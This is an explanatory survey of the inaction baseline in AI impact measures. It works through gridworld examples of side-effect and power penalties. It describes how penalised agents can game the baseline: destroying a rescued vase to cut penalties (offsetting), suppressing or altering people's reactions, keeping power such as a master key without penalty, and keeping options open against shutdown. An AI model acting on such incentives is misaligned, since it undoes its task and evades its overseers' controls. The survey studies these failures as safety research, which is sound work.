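# The inaction baseline in AI impact measures and why it fails to limit an agent's gain in power

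## Background: agents, rewards and penalties for changing the world

An impact measure is a rule that lowers an AI agent's reward according to how far the agent has changed the world. AI safety researchers proposed such rules because a system built to pursue one goal may do damage that its designers never thought to forbid. Any such rule must compare the world with some other state. One natural choice is the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.

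The idea developed around reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward. A toy world of six squares is enough to introduce the few terms needed.

### A robot, a vase and six squares

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts in the top-left square, its goal is the top-right square, and a vase stands in the square between them. If the robot drives into the vase's square, the vase breaks permanently.

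A *state* is a full description of this world at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. There are eleven states, because the robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and in any of six once it is broken. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, which is either to move one square up, down, left or right, or to do nothing (called a no-op and written ∅). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step. Here it is 1 when the robot reaches the goal, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The states, actions and rewards, together with the rules for how each action changes the state, make up a Markov decision process. Those rules can involve chance, but in this grid they do not.

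Later reward counts for less. A reward that arrives $n$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^n$ of its face amount, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the straight route to the goal, through the vase, takes two moves and is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The route around the vase (down, right, right, up) takes four moves and is worth about 0.656. So the optimal policy breaks the vase. The robot does this without malfunctioning, because its reward function contains no term for vases and the straight route is worth 0.154 more.

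### Why penalise change in general

A designer can subtract reward when the agent breaks the vase, which solves the problem for the vase but not for anything else in the house. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that the goal "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and that "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing every cell in her body. A designer can add a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, and so on, but the list has to grow as the agent becomes more capable, because it then has more ways to do harm.

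Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this to the frame problem in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that one must specify what should stay the same as well as what should change. Lindner and colleagues divide a reward function into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers have a fair chance of getting the task part right because they have thought about the task they are building the agent for. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

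Penalising large change of any kind is a crude stand-in for that second part. Lindner and colleagues defend it with an argument from Rohin Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is big. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was a large event. A designer can also err towards overestimating impact, because this makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

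This has limits, because measuring the size of a change requires a unit. Naiff and Goel repeat one of Armstrong's thought experiments, in which an AI's actions nudge the Earth very slightly off balance, so that a billion years later the planets are far from where they would have been. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison. The choice of what to measure therefore has to reflect some knowledge of what people care about. The hope is that an adequate measure needs much less of that knowledge than a complete account of human values would.

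Ordinary side effects are easy to find in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket after answering a customer's email. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. Much of that 12.8% comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Measuring these rates required the benchmark's designers to specify which changes were allowed in each task, work that a general impact measure would make unnecessary.

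### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each time step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ is the state chosen for comparison. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and $\beta$ is the weight on that number. Other papers write the weight as $\mu$ or $\lambda$.

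The six-square example shows how the weight $\beta$ affects which route is worth more. Let the baseline be the world in which the robot never moved and the vase is whole, and let $d$ be 1 whenever the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. On the straight route the vase is broken after both the first and second moves, so the discounted penalty is $(0.9 + 0.81)\beta = 1.71\beta$ and the route is worth $0.81 - 1.71\beta$. The detour leaves the vase whole and is still worth 0.656, so it is worth more than the straight route once $\beta$ exceeds 0.09.

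If the bottom row is walled off, the only way to the goal is through the vase. The robot can stay where it is and earn 0, or go through and earn $0.81 - 1.71\beta$, which is positive as long as $\beta$ is below about 0.47. With any weight between 0.09 and 0.47, the robot therefore avoids the vase when there is another route to the goal and breaks it when there is none. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility, and they illustrate it with an agent that has to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from breaking eggs however high the reward for the omelette, whereas a penalty lets it break them if the reward is large enough.

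The toy example is easier than a real case. Somebody had to think of the vase to include it in the deviation measure, and the right range for $\beta$ came from arithmetic that nobody can do for a real house. Armstrong and Levinstein considered finding the weight by experiment, starting with one so large that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They did not think this especially safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times without effect and then, on the next step, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system is running, using conformal methods (statistical techniques that give guarantees from a finite amount of data). It obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is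 less reassuring where a single bad outcome would be irreparable.

The penalty goes back to Armstrong, who asked for help with the idea in a forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, and then developed it with Levinstein. They define the AI's utility as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task and $R$ measures impact. They put an upper limit on $u$ and none on $R$, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh unlimited disruption. They measure impact against a world in which the AI never successfully switches on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagine the start signal crossing a patch of unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

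Armstrong and Levinstein also saw that everything has some physical impact. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for the other candidate and changes the result of an election. They do not want to count this as high impact, since many other small events could have changed the result of such a close vote. They want to compare the changes that someone could predict beforehand.

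### Baseline and deviation as separate choices

Krakovna and colleagues observed that a designer can choose the baseline $s'$ and the deviation measure $d$ independently. The baseline might be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The deviation measure might count the states that the agent can still reach, or the reward that it could still collect. Separating the two choices helps to identify which one causes a problem. Krakovna and colleagues blame the baseline when a penalty gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things, and the deviation measure when the penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

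Krakovna, who writes on LessWrong as Vika, explained in the discussion under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that a baseline is what happens by default, which is easily confused with what ought to happen. The baseline is used to filter out whatever the agent did not cause. For example, if the agent is never deployed and a person dies, that death is not part of the agent's impact.

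In practice, the weight and the agent's model of the world also matter. Lindner and colleagues treat the weight as a separate design choice, and Naiff and Goel add the model. The model matters a good deal for the inaction baseline because once the agent has acted, nobody can observe the world in which it did nothing, so the agent has to predict it.

### Broken vases and gains in power

Alexander Turner, commenting on Vika's post, distinguished two purposes an impact measure might have. One is to penalise undesirable side effects, such as breaking vases, or running over ten cats when the alternative was two pigeons. The other is to stop a very capable agent from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. Turner thought that many people have side effects in mind when they consider impact measures. He usually thinks of power, because he believes that trying to prevent a superhuman agent's side effects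 is hopeless unless something also limits its power. He later collected his work on the subject in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the other. Turner gives the example of a vase that breaks on the far side of the planet. The breakage doesn't affect what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on changes in the agent's options won't count it. Conversely, an agent that quietly copies every password in an office breaks nothing, but it can now do much more than it could before.

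Koen Holtman, another researcher in the same discussion, agreed that limiting power should require less built-in knowledge of the world (that cats differ from pigeons, say) than preventing side effects. But he doubted that looking at one agent alone would be enough. He thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals act in the same environment, so the theory needs a model with at least two players. Turner replied that a minimal design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. The words "for itself" matter a lot, because an agent can also set another machine to work.

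Limiting an agent's gain in power is a harder test for the inaction baseline than preventing damage such as broken vases, and it matters more. Turner wanted the penalty to limit power, so it fails if the agent breaks no vases but takes control of a building.

### Power as attainable utility

Testing whether a penalty limits power requires a way to measure power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In this sense, having money increases a person's power and being handcuffed reduces it. An agent with a master key can achieve more goals than the same agent without one, whatever its own goal is.

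In a decision process a goal is a reward function, and the optimal value of a state measures how well the agent could do at that goal from there. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this quantity attainable utility. For a reward function $R$ and a state $s$ it is

$$V_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_k)\right]$$

where $s_0 = s$ and the later states are those the agent passes through under the policy $\pi$. In words, it is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it dropped its task now and pursued $R$ from then on. When $R$ serves only for measurement, and nobody wants the agent to pursue it, it is an *auxiliary reward*.

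Suppose a locked store-room lies three moves from the robot, and $R$ gives a reward of 1 for entering it. If the robot has no way to get the key, its attainable utility for this goal is 0. If it has the key in its gripper, its attainable utility is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, even if it never goes near the door, because attainable utility measures what the robot could do.

The store-room example covers only one goal, but power is supposed to cover many. In their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues therefore average over reward functions, after subtracting the reward for the present state (which the agent can no longer affect) and rescaling. If every place in a world has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end gets ½ on average. An agent that can settle in either of two places picks the better one and averages ⅔. With nine places to choose from, all one move away,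 it would average 9/10. More options mean more power, though each extra option adds less than the one before.

The same paper proves that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite decision processes, which real learned systems only approximate, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. The theorem still gives designers a reason to limit an agent's power even when its task is harmless, because harmless tasks can also create the incentive to keep options open.

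A penalty can't average over every possible goal in practice, so it uses a sample. In the small grids of *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues normally used thirty randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and found that as few as five could steer the agent away from a side effect that none of those rewards described. They take this as a sign that an agent better able to achieve one goal tends to be better able to achieve others. This is perhaps unsurprising in a world of a few dozen squares, where almost every goal amounts to getting somewhere or moving something.

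Attainable utility is always defined for a particular agent. The maximum in the formula is taken over only the policies that this robot could follow.

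## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

Researchers mostly choose among three baseline states for the penalty formula. For example, suppose a designer switches on a robot in a room with a shut window, a chair, and a sandwich on a table. In the first time step, the robot opens the window. In the second, it crosses the room while a person eats the sandwich. In the third, it moves the chair. The table below shows the actual history alongside the three comparison states.

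| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Room after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | opens window | crosses room | moves chair | window open, sandwich gone, chair moved |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | opens window | crosses room | ∅ | window open, sandwich gone, chair in place |
| Inaction baseline | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | window shut, sandwich gone, chair in place |
| Starting-state baseline | (frozen) | (frozen) | (frozen) | window shut, sandwich whole, chair in place |

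The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the room when the robot was switched on, $s_0$, however much time has passed. The *inaction baseline*, which Krakovna and colleagues write as $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the room would be in after $t$ steps if the robot had taken only no-ops since it was switched on. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the room would be in if the robot had acted as it did until the latest step and then taken a no-op.

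After the third step, the starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the window, the chair and the sandwich, though the robot never touched the sandwich. The inaction baseline penalizes it for the window and the chair. The stepwise baseline penalizes it only for the chair, because the robot had already been penalized for the window when it opened it. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for the open window recurs at every step until somebody shuts it, which causes much of the trouble described below.

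Turner and colleagues treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged as they like. The inaction baseline fits one where processes already under way will make it suit them, and the stepwise baseline fits one that people keep rearranging in response to the agent's actions.

### Never switched on, or on and idle

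"Had the agent done nothing" has two meanings. Armstrong and Levinstein mean that the start signal never arrived and the AI stayed off. In most later work, the phrase means that the agent is running but outputs only no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues treat the two as equivalent by assuming that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. This assumption is harmless in a small simulated grid, but Lindner and colleagues note in passing that it can fail elsewhere, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

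Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot and it stands motionless in a corridor. People walk around it, somebody calls an engineer, and the manager orders a different model. None of this happens if the robot never leaves its crate. The no-op definition includes these reactions in the baseline, so the robot isn't penalized for causing them, whereas the never-switched-on definition counts them as its impact. The two definitions also differ for software. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the no-op for a system that produces text, but a user who gets a blank reply will probably try again, while a user without the system will ask a colleague.

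Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the two meanings separately. Their agent has an action called "stay", and a separate set of transition probabilities describes the world with no agent deployed. In their worked example, people are gradually moving the state of a grid towards a square they like. Once the designer deploys the agent, its actions determine the movement, so an agent that always stayed would freeze the state where it was. The frozen grid is worth about 4.1 in discounted reward, and the grid without an agent about 7.8. Marklund and colleagues use the no-agent world to judge an agent's performance, not to penalise it, but the two baselines would differ in the same way if used in a penalty.

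Armstrong and Levinstein suggest narrowing it by sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether the AI is active. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence.

Their own definition has a different problem, because people would also react to an AI that failed to start. The designers made the failure extremely unlikely, so if it happened they might conclude that all their models were wrong and behave erratically. Or they might press the button again, and then the baseline world would contain the AI after all. Armstrong proposed a fix in *humans get different counterfactuals*. The start signal passes through two gates. The first blocks it one time in a hundred, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI compares the world with the one where the second gate blocked the signal, but people can't tell which gate was responsible.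 If ε is one in a million, they will be about 99.99% sure it was the first gate, so they will behave as they would after an ordinary one-in-a-hundred failure. A failure that common is also likely enough for them to plan for, for example by committing not to try again immediately.

Other AIs can make the comparison misleading under either definition. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a problem, credited to Armstrong, in which two AIs share a task and each would do all of it if the other stopped. The world would look much the same if only one of them did nothing, so each can assign itself almost no impact even though together they change a great deal.

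Someone also has to choose a default before the agent runs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) leaves that choice to future work when the designer has not supplied a no-op. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers pricing the risky actions of software agents, writes the no-op into the contract. An operator who could choose it after seeing the price would pick whichever default made the agent's action look cheapest. From here on, "doing nothing" means taking no-ops unless otherwise stated.

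### Leaving out what the agent did not cause

The main argument for the inaction baseline is that it gives the agent no reason for *interference*, which means stopping changes that other people or nature would have brought about. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate interference with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A robot's only task is to walk to a goal square, while a dish moves towards a hungry customer who will eat it at the end of the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible loss, so the robot can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Under the inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so removing the dish would not lower the robot's penalty.

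In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty (or, in their version, a bonus for keeping future tasks possible) remains. If any policy then scores better than the default policy, there is an interference incentive. The inaction baseline passes this test in any world without chance, because an agent that only takes no-ops is always in the baseline state. Its deviation is therefore zero at every step, and no policy can do better if the deviation measure is never negative.

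Without a baseline, interference is hard to avoid. The same paper describes a world with two states, which moves permanently from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. An agent that earns a bonus for keeping future tasks possible will prevent the change unless tasks that need the second state are much more likely than tasks that need the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, tasks that need the second state must be at least ten times as likely.

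Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The robot should not restrain the person when they would knock it over, and it should still be penalized for breaking the vase itself when they would not. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the comparison should be with what would have happened on this particular occasion, not with an average over everything that might have happened. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers. They say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

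The formal result is also narrower than it seems, because it concerns an agent with no task. Once the agent has done something useful, people respond, and their responses are departures from the world in which it did nothing. The agent therefore still has a reason to suppress people's reactions to it, even though the inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere with events it had no part in. Arbital gives the extreme case of an AI that alters its programmers so that they go on acting as they would have if it had done nothing.

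### The rescued vase

Turner and colleagues found a similar problem, called *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes what it has achieved. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing items that somebody threw out by mistake might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. The vase would have been destroyed if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the inaction baseline, and the impact measure penalizes the robot for as long as the vase survives.

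Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase and a penalty of 0.02 for each step the vase stays intact, and the run lasts another twenty steps with no discounting. Rescuing the vase and keeping it is still worthwhile, with a total of 0.6, but the robot gets 0.98 if it throws the vase away after one step.

This looks worse for larger tasks. As Arbital points out, an AI that has cured cancer could bring the world's yearly death count back to its baseline by arranging other deaths. Naiff and Goel add that undoing old effects is more dangerous than undoing recent ones, because people may have made decisions that rely on the old effects.

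Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The robot is penalized for the rescue once, in the same step in which it earns the reward. After that, the default is that the vase stays where it is, so throwing it away would count as a new departure from doing nothing. In July 2020 Vika described the stepwise baseline as the one people considered best. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) presents the same three baselines and chooses the stepwise one, also to prevent offsetting.

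### The open door and the red light

Krakovna recommended the stepwise baseline in her earlier paper but changed her mind in 2020. Her argument is based on delayed effects.

If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. From then on, it will break even if the agent does nothing, so a plain stepwise comparison never counts the damage. The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates a series of no-ops from the current state and another from the baseline state, then compares the results. The vase breaks only in the first run, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go.

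That works for the high-rise, but Krakovna and colleagues constructed a case where it doesn't. An agent has to go from a house to a store, and it must open the front door to get out. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the total penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door, and it leaves without closing it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house where the door never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

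In the version in Vika's post, a car must drive along a straight road from A to B, passing a red light at a pedestrian crossing. Once the car has accelerated, a no-op means continuing at the same speed. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, because the rollout predicts the collision, and braking later doesn't remove that penalty. From then on, running the light counts as doing nothing, and stopping would probably incur a penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent should stop. In a comment on the post, Armstrong took the example to show that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that what the agent should plan to do at the start differs from what it should do once it is under way.

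Closing the door and braking at the light are both forms of offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did earlier. Krakovna points out that designers sometimes want offsetting, depending on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, but saving the vase was the rescue robot's task. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases. The stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to undo anything, while the inaction baseline keeps it, and Krakovna thought the task reward could then determine which effects the agent should undo. Nobody can list everything an agent should not do, but saying which results should last is part of defining the task.

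She offered two ways of doing this. The designer can reward the agent in every state where the task stays done. If the rescue robot in the numerical example receives 0.05 for each step with an intact vase, instead of a single reward of 1, it nets 0.03 per step after the penalty and has no reason to throw the vase away. Alternatively, the designer can restart the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. The no-ops then start from that moment, when the vase is already safe, so destroying it would count as a deviation. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. It also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run, or the agent could avoid the penalty for damage that happens later.

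Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding finished states for three reasons. The reward may have to be so large that the agent pursues those states and ignores the side effects that come with them. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns reward throughout. An agent that continues to collect reward after finishing also has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline.

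Neither remedy limits the agent's gain in power. Suppose the rescue robot picks up a master key on its way to the vase. Its reward for an intact vase is the same with or without the key, so only the deviation measure can discourage it from keeping the key. Restarting the baseline makes the problem worse. The robot already has the key when it collects its reward, so the new baseline includes the key and the robot is no longer penalized for having it. An agent that earns several rewards in a row could keep what it gained on the way to each one without further penalty.

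The stepwise baseline still has a practical advantage because the agent can compute it from the previous state alone. The inaction baseline also requires knowing how many steps have passed since the start. Vika suggests sampling one state from the no-op run and using it throughout, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with a run of no-ops.

### When doing nothing is a disaster

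A no-op can be the worst action available to an agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilt in the crash anyway.

The inaction baseline avoids this if the trip began in a garage, because the comparison is with a parked car. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case the inaction baseline also ends in a crash. The no-op could be replaced with a better default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that this is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe default policy, which takes time and is not always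 feasible. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the default would be closer to what normally happens.

Lindner and colleagues say that the default should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that it need not be, because it only has to filter out what the agent did not cause. That is reasonable when the bad outcome would have happened without the agent. It is less convincing for the car, which crashes only because the agent has the wheel and does nothing. If the baseline is instead that the agent never took over, in Armstrong and Levinstein's sense, a human is driving and the car does not crash.

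In a comment on Krakovna's post, adamShimi observed that the baseline looks like what should happen in some examples and like what should not happen in others, such as the car hitting the pedestrian. He asked whether an impact measure ought to judge the baseline first, and penalise departures from it only when it is good. In reply, Krakovna distinguished what happens by default from what ought to happen. She added that specifying what should happen usually takes human input about the particular environment, which impact measures are meant to work without. She also suspected that part of the intuition came from the wording, because "killing someone by not doing something" implies responsibility and "someone dying while you are doing nothing" does not.

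Her reply holds for the baseline, but the designer still has to judge which departures from it to penalise. For example, a measure that penalises change in either direction may penalise an agent for saving a person who would have died by default, because the rescue moves the world away from the baseline.

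## Estimating the inaction baseline in a gridworld

In a small simulated world, a program can compute the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Researchers mostly use *gridworlds*, which are boards of a few dozen squares like the one with the robot and the vase. The procedure, which Krakovna and colleagues wrote out as an algorithm in their 2020 paper, runs a second copy of the world alongside the first:

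1. Before the agent acts, copy the starting state, so that $s'_0 = s_0$.
2. Each time the agent takes an action, apply a no-op to the copy, using a model of the environment.
3. Store the result as the baseline state for that time step.
4. Compare the agent's state at time $t$ with the stored state at time $t$, and subtract the weighted difference from the reward.

Naiff and Goel write the stored state as $s'_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$, where $T_\varnothing$ is the rule for what one no-op does to a state and the superscript means applying it $t$ times. The formula doesn't include the agent's actions, so in a world without chance, a program can compute the whole list of stored states before the run begins.

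### Static, moving and random worlds

In some gridworlds, nothing changes unless the agent acts. One is Box, from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that DeepMind published in 2017. Box contains an agent, a goal and a box that blocks the way. If the agent stands still, nothing moves, so every stored state is the starting state. The inaction baseline is then identical to the starting-state baseline, and no experiment in such a world can distinguish them.

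The baseline state changes from step to step if the environment has a conveyor belt. In Sushi, the gridworld version of the restaurant described earlier, the belt advances one square after every action, including a no-op. In each successive stored state, the dish is one square further along, until the customer eats it. The program has to compare the state at step 6 with stored state 6, because comparing it with the stored state from any other step would count the belt's movement as an effect of the agent's actions.

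In a random world, two runs of no-ops from the same start can end differently, so the baseline is a distribution over states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) addresses this in a larger test world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every square is alive or dead and its eight neighbours determine what it becomes next. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create living squares at random. To estimate the baseline at time $t$, Wainwright and Eckersley advance a copy of the starting state by $t$ steps without the agent, then keep running it and collect 1,000 of the states that follow. They collect another 1,000 after the end of the agent's run. They then calculate how often each kind of cell occupies each square in each collection, and measure how much cell density would have to move, and how far, to turn one collection into the other.

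This method uses one long run in place of a thousand separate ones. That is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns soon settle down or keep regrowing in much the same way, but not in a world that never returns to states like its earlier ones. The sampling also leaves some noise. With 1,000 states, two collections from runs in which the agent did nothing still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. An idle agent would therefore show a small impact, which can't happen in a world without chance. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many states.

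Chaotic worlds, where tiny differences grow quickly, are even harder. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in such a world produces a state very different from the stored one. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight is high, but if the weight is low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer distinguish serious damage from ordinary turbulence. Comparing averages, as in SafeLife, helps because two turbulent regions with similar densities count as similar. But Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse descriptions like these solve the problem in general, because a small disturbance can also change things they include, such as the weather.

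### The vase on the belt

The second belt world, Vase, tests for offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks if it reaches the far end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the run lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the vase takes four steps to reach the end of the belt. The agent pushes the vase off in step 1 and would need five more steps to walk round it and push it back on. The penalty is 1 for every step on which the actual vase is whole but the vase in the stored baseline state is broken.

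| Steps | Vase in the baseline | Agent keeps the vase off the belt | Agent puts the vase back in step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | whole | whole, no penalty | whole, no penalty |
| 4–8 | broken | whole, penalty 5 | whole, penalty 5 |
| 9–20 | broken | whole, penalty 12 | broken, no penalty |
| Reward minus penalty | | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Putting the vase back earns 12 points more. The agent has already collected the 50, and from step 9 its world matches the baseline again.

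Adjusting the weight $\beta$ doesn't help. Keeping the rescued vase earns $50 - 17\beta$ and putting it back earns $50 - 5\beta$, so putting it back is better for every positive $\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.9, keeping the vase is worse than doing nothing. Between about 2.9 and 10, rescuing the vase and then destroying it is the only one of the two plans that is better than doing nothing. Under the starting-state baseline, the comparison vase is always whole, so the agent can keep the real one without any penalty.

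### A model of no-ops and a clock

To compute the stored states, the program needs to know what a no-op does in each state that a run of no-ops passes through. In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model. For the 2020 paper, they let the agent learn the effects of no-ops from experience, and assumed that a no-op changes nothing in any state where the agent had not yet tried one. The results were similar to those with a perfect model.

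This result is encouraging, but the baseline is easier to estimate in a small grid. An agent choosing at random among five actions will do nothing for the first four steps in about one run in 625, which is often enough when training lasts 50,000 runs. In a task that takes a thousand steps, the agent would almost never do nothing throughout, so it would have to predict the baseline by generalising from other experience. An error early in the predicted run could then affect every later baseline state.

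The program also needs the number of steps since the start, so the same state can carry different penalties at different times. In the vase example, an intact vase beside the belt carries no penalty at step 3 and a 1-point penalty at step 4, although the room may look the same. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action determine the reward (the Markov property), and a learner that stores one value per state can't represent both penalties.

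The simpler of Krakovna's two remedies uses one randomly chosen state from the stored list as the baseline for the whole run. If the agent doesn't know which state the program picked, its expected penalty no longer depends on the time. In the vase example, 17 of the 20 stored states contain a broken vase, so an intact vase adds an expected penalty of 0.85 per step. The expected total is still 17 if the agent keeps the vase for 20 steps, but 6.8 if it puts the vase back, because the vase then stays whole for eight steps.

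A commenter objected that her other remedy, a single penalty computed at the start, depends on the agent's entire policy, which seems no easier for a learning algorithm to handle. Krakovna replied that the program could choose a random number of steps $N$, simulate the agent's policy and the no-ops for $N$ steps each, and compare the final states. This requires a complete model of the environment, because the program has to predict the effects of the agent's other actions as well as its no-ops. It also doesn't remove the offsetting, because a kept vase differs from the baseline for 17 of the 20 possible values of $N$, and a replaced one for only 5.

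A more direct option is to add the step number to the state. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, study rewards that depend on an agent's history. They combine the environment's state with the state of a small machine that tracks the relevant history, and prove that a policy then needs only the combined state. In a world without randomness, the step number is all the history that the inaction-baseline penalty needs, and adding it makes the table up to 20 times as large in a 20-step run. In a random world, the program would have to add the baseline state itself, which could square the number of entries.

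### Learning what the agent could reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted deviation measures that don't mention particular objects such as the vase, so they started from *reachability*. If the quickest route from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $n$ steps, then $R(x; y) = \gamma^n$, and if there is no route it is 0. The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

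$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. For example, a room with two vases and nothing else that can change has four states. With $\gamma = 1$, reachability depends only on whether a route exists. Breaking one vase then puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both gives a penalty of 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, because the agent can't restore the baseline state once it has broken a vase.

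The agent learns these reachabilities by acting. Its table begins with a 1 for reaching each state from itself and a 0 everywhere else. When the agent moves from state B to state C, the program takes every state that leads to B and every state reachable from C, according to the table, and calculates the length of the route between them through the new step. It keeps that route if it is shorter than the best one so far. If the agent has seen A lead to B in one run and B lead to C in another, the table will contain a two-step route from A to C that the agent has never travelled. The method assumes that an action always has the same result.

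Attainable utility, the measure of power introduced earlier, needs a table of values for each auxiliary reward. When the agent sees that state $x$ leads to state $y$, the program checks whether going to $y$ improves on the best value known for $x$:

$$V_R(x) \leftarrow \max\bigl(V_R(x),\; R(x) + \gamma V_R(y)\bigr)$$

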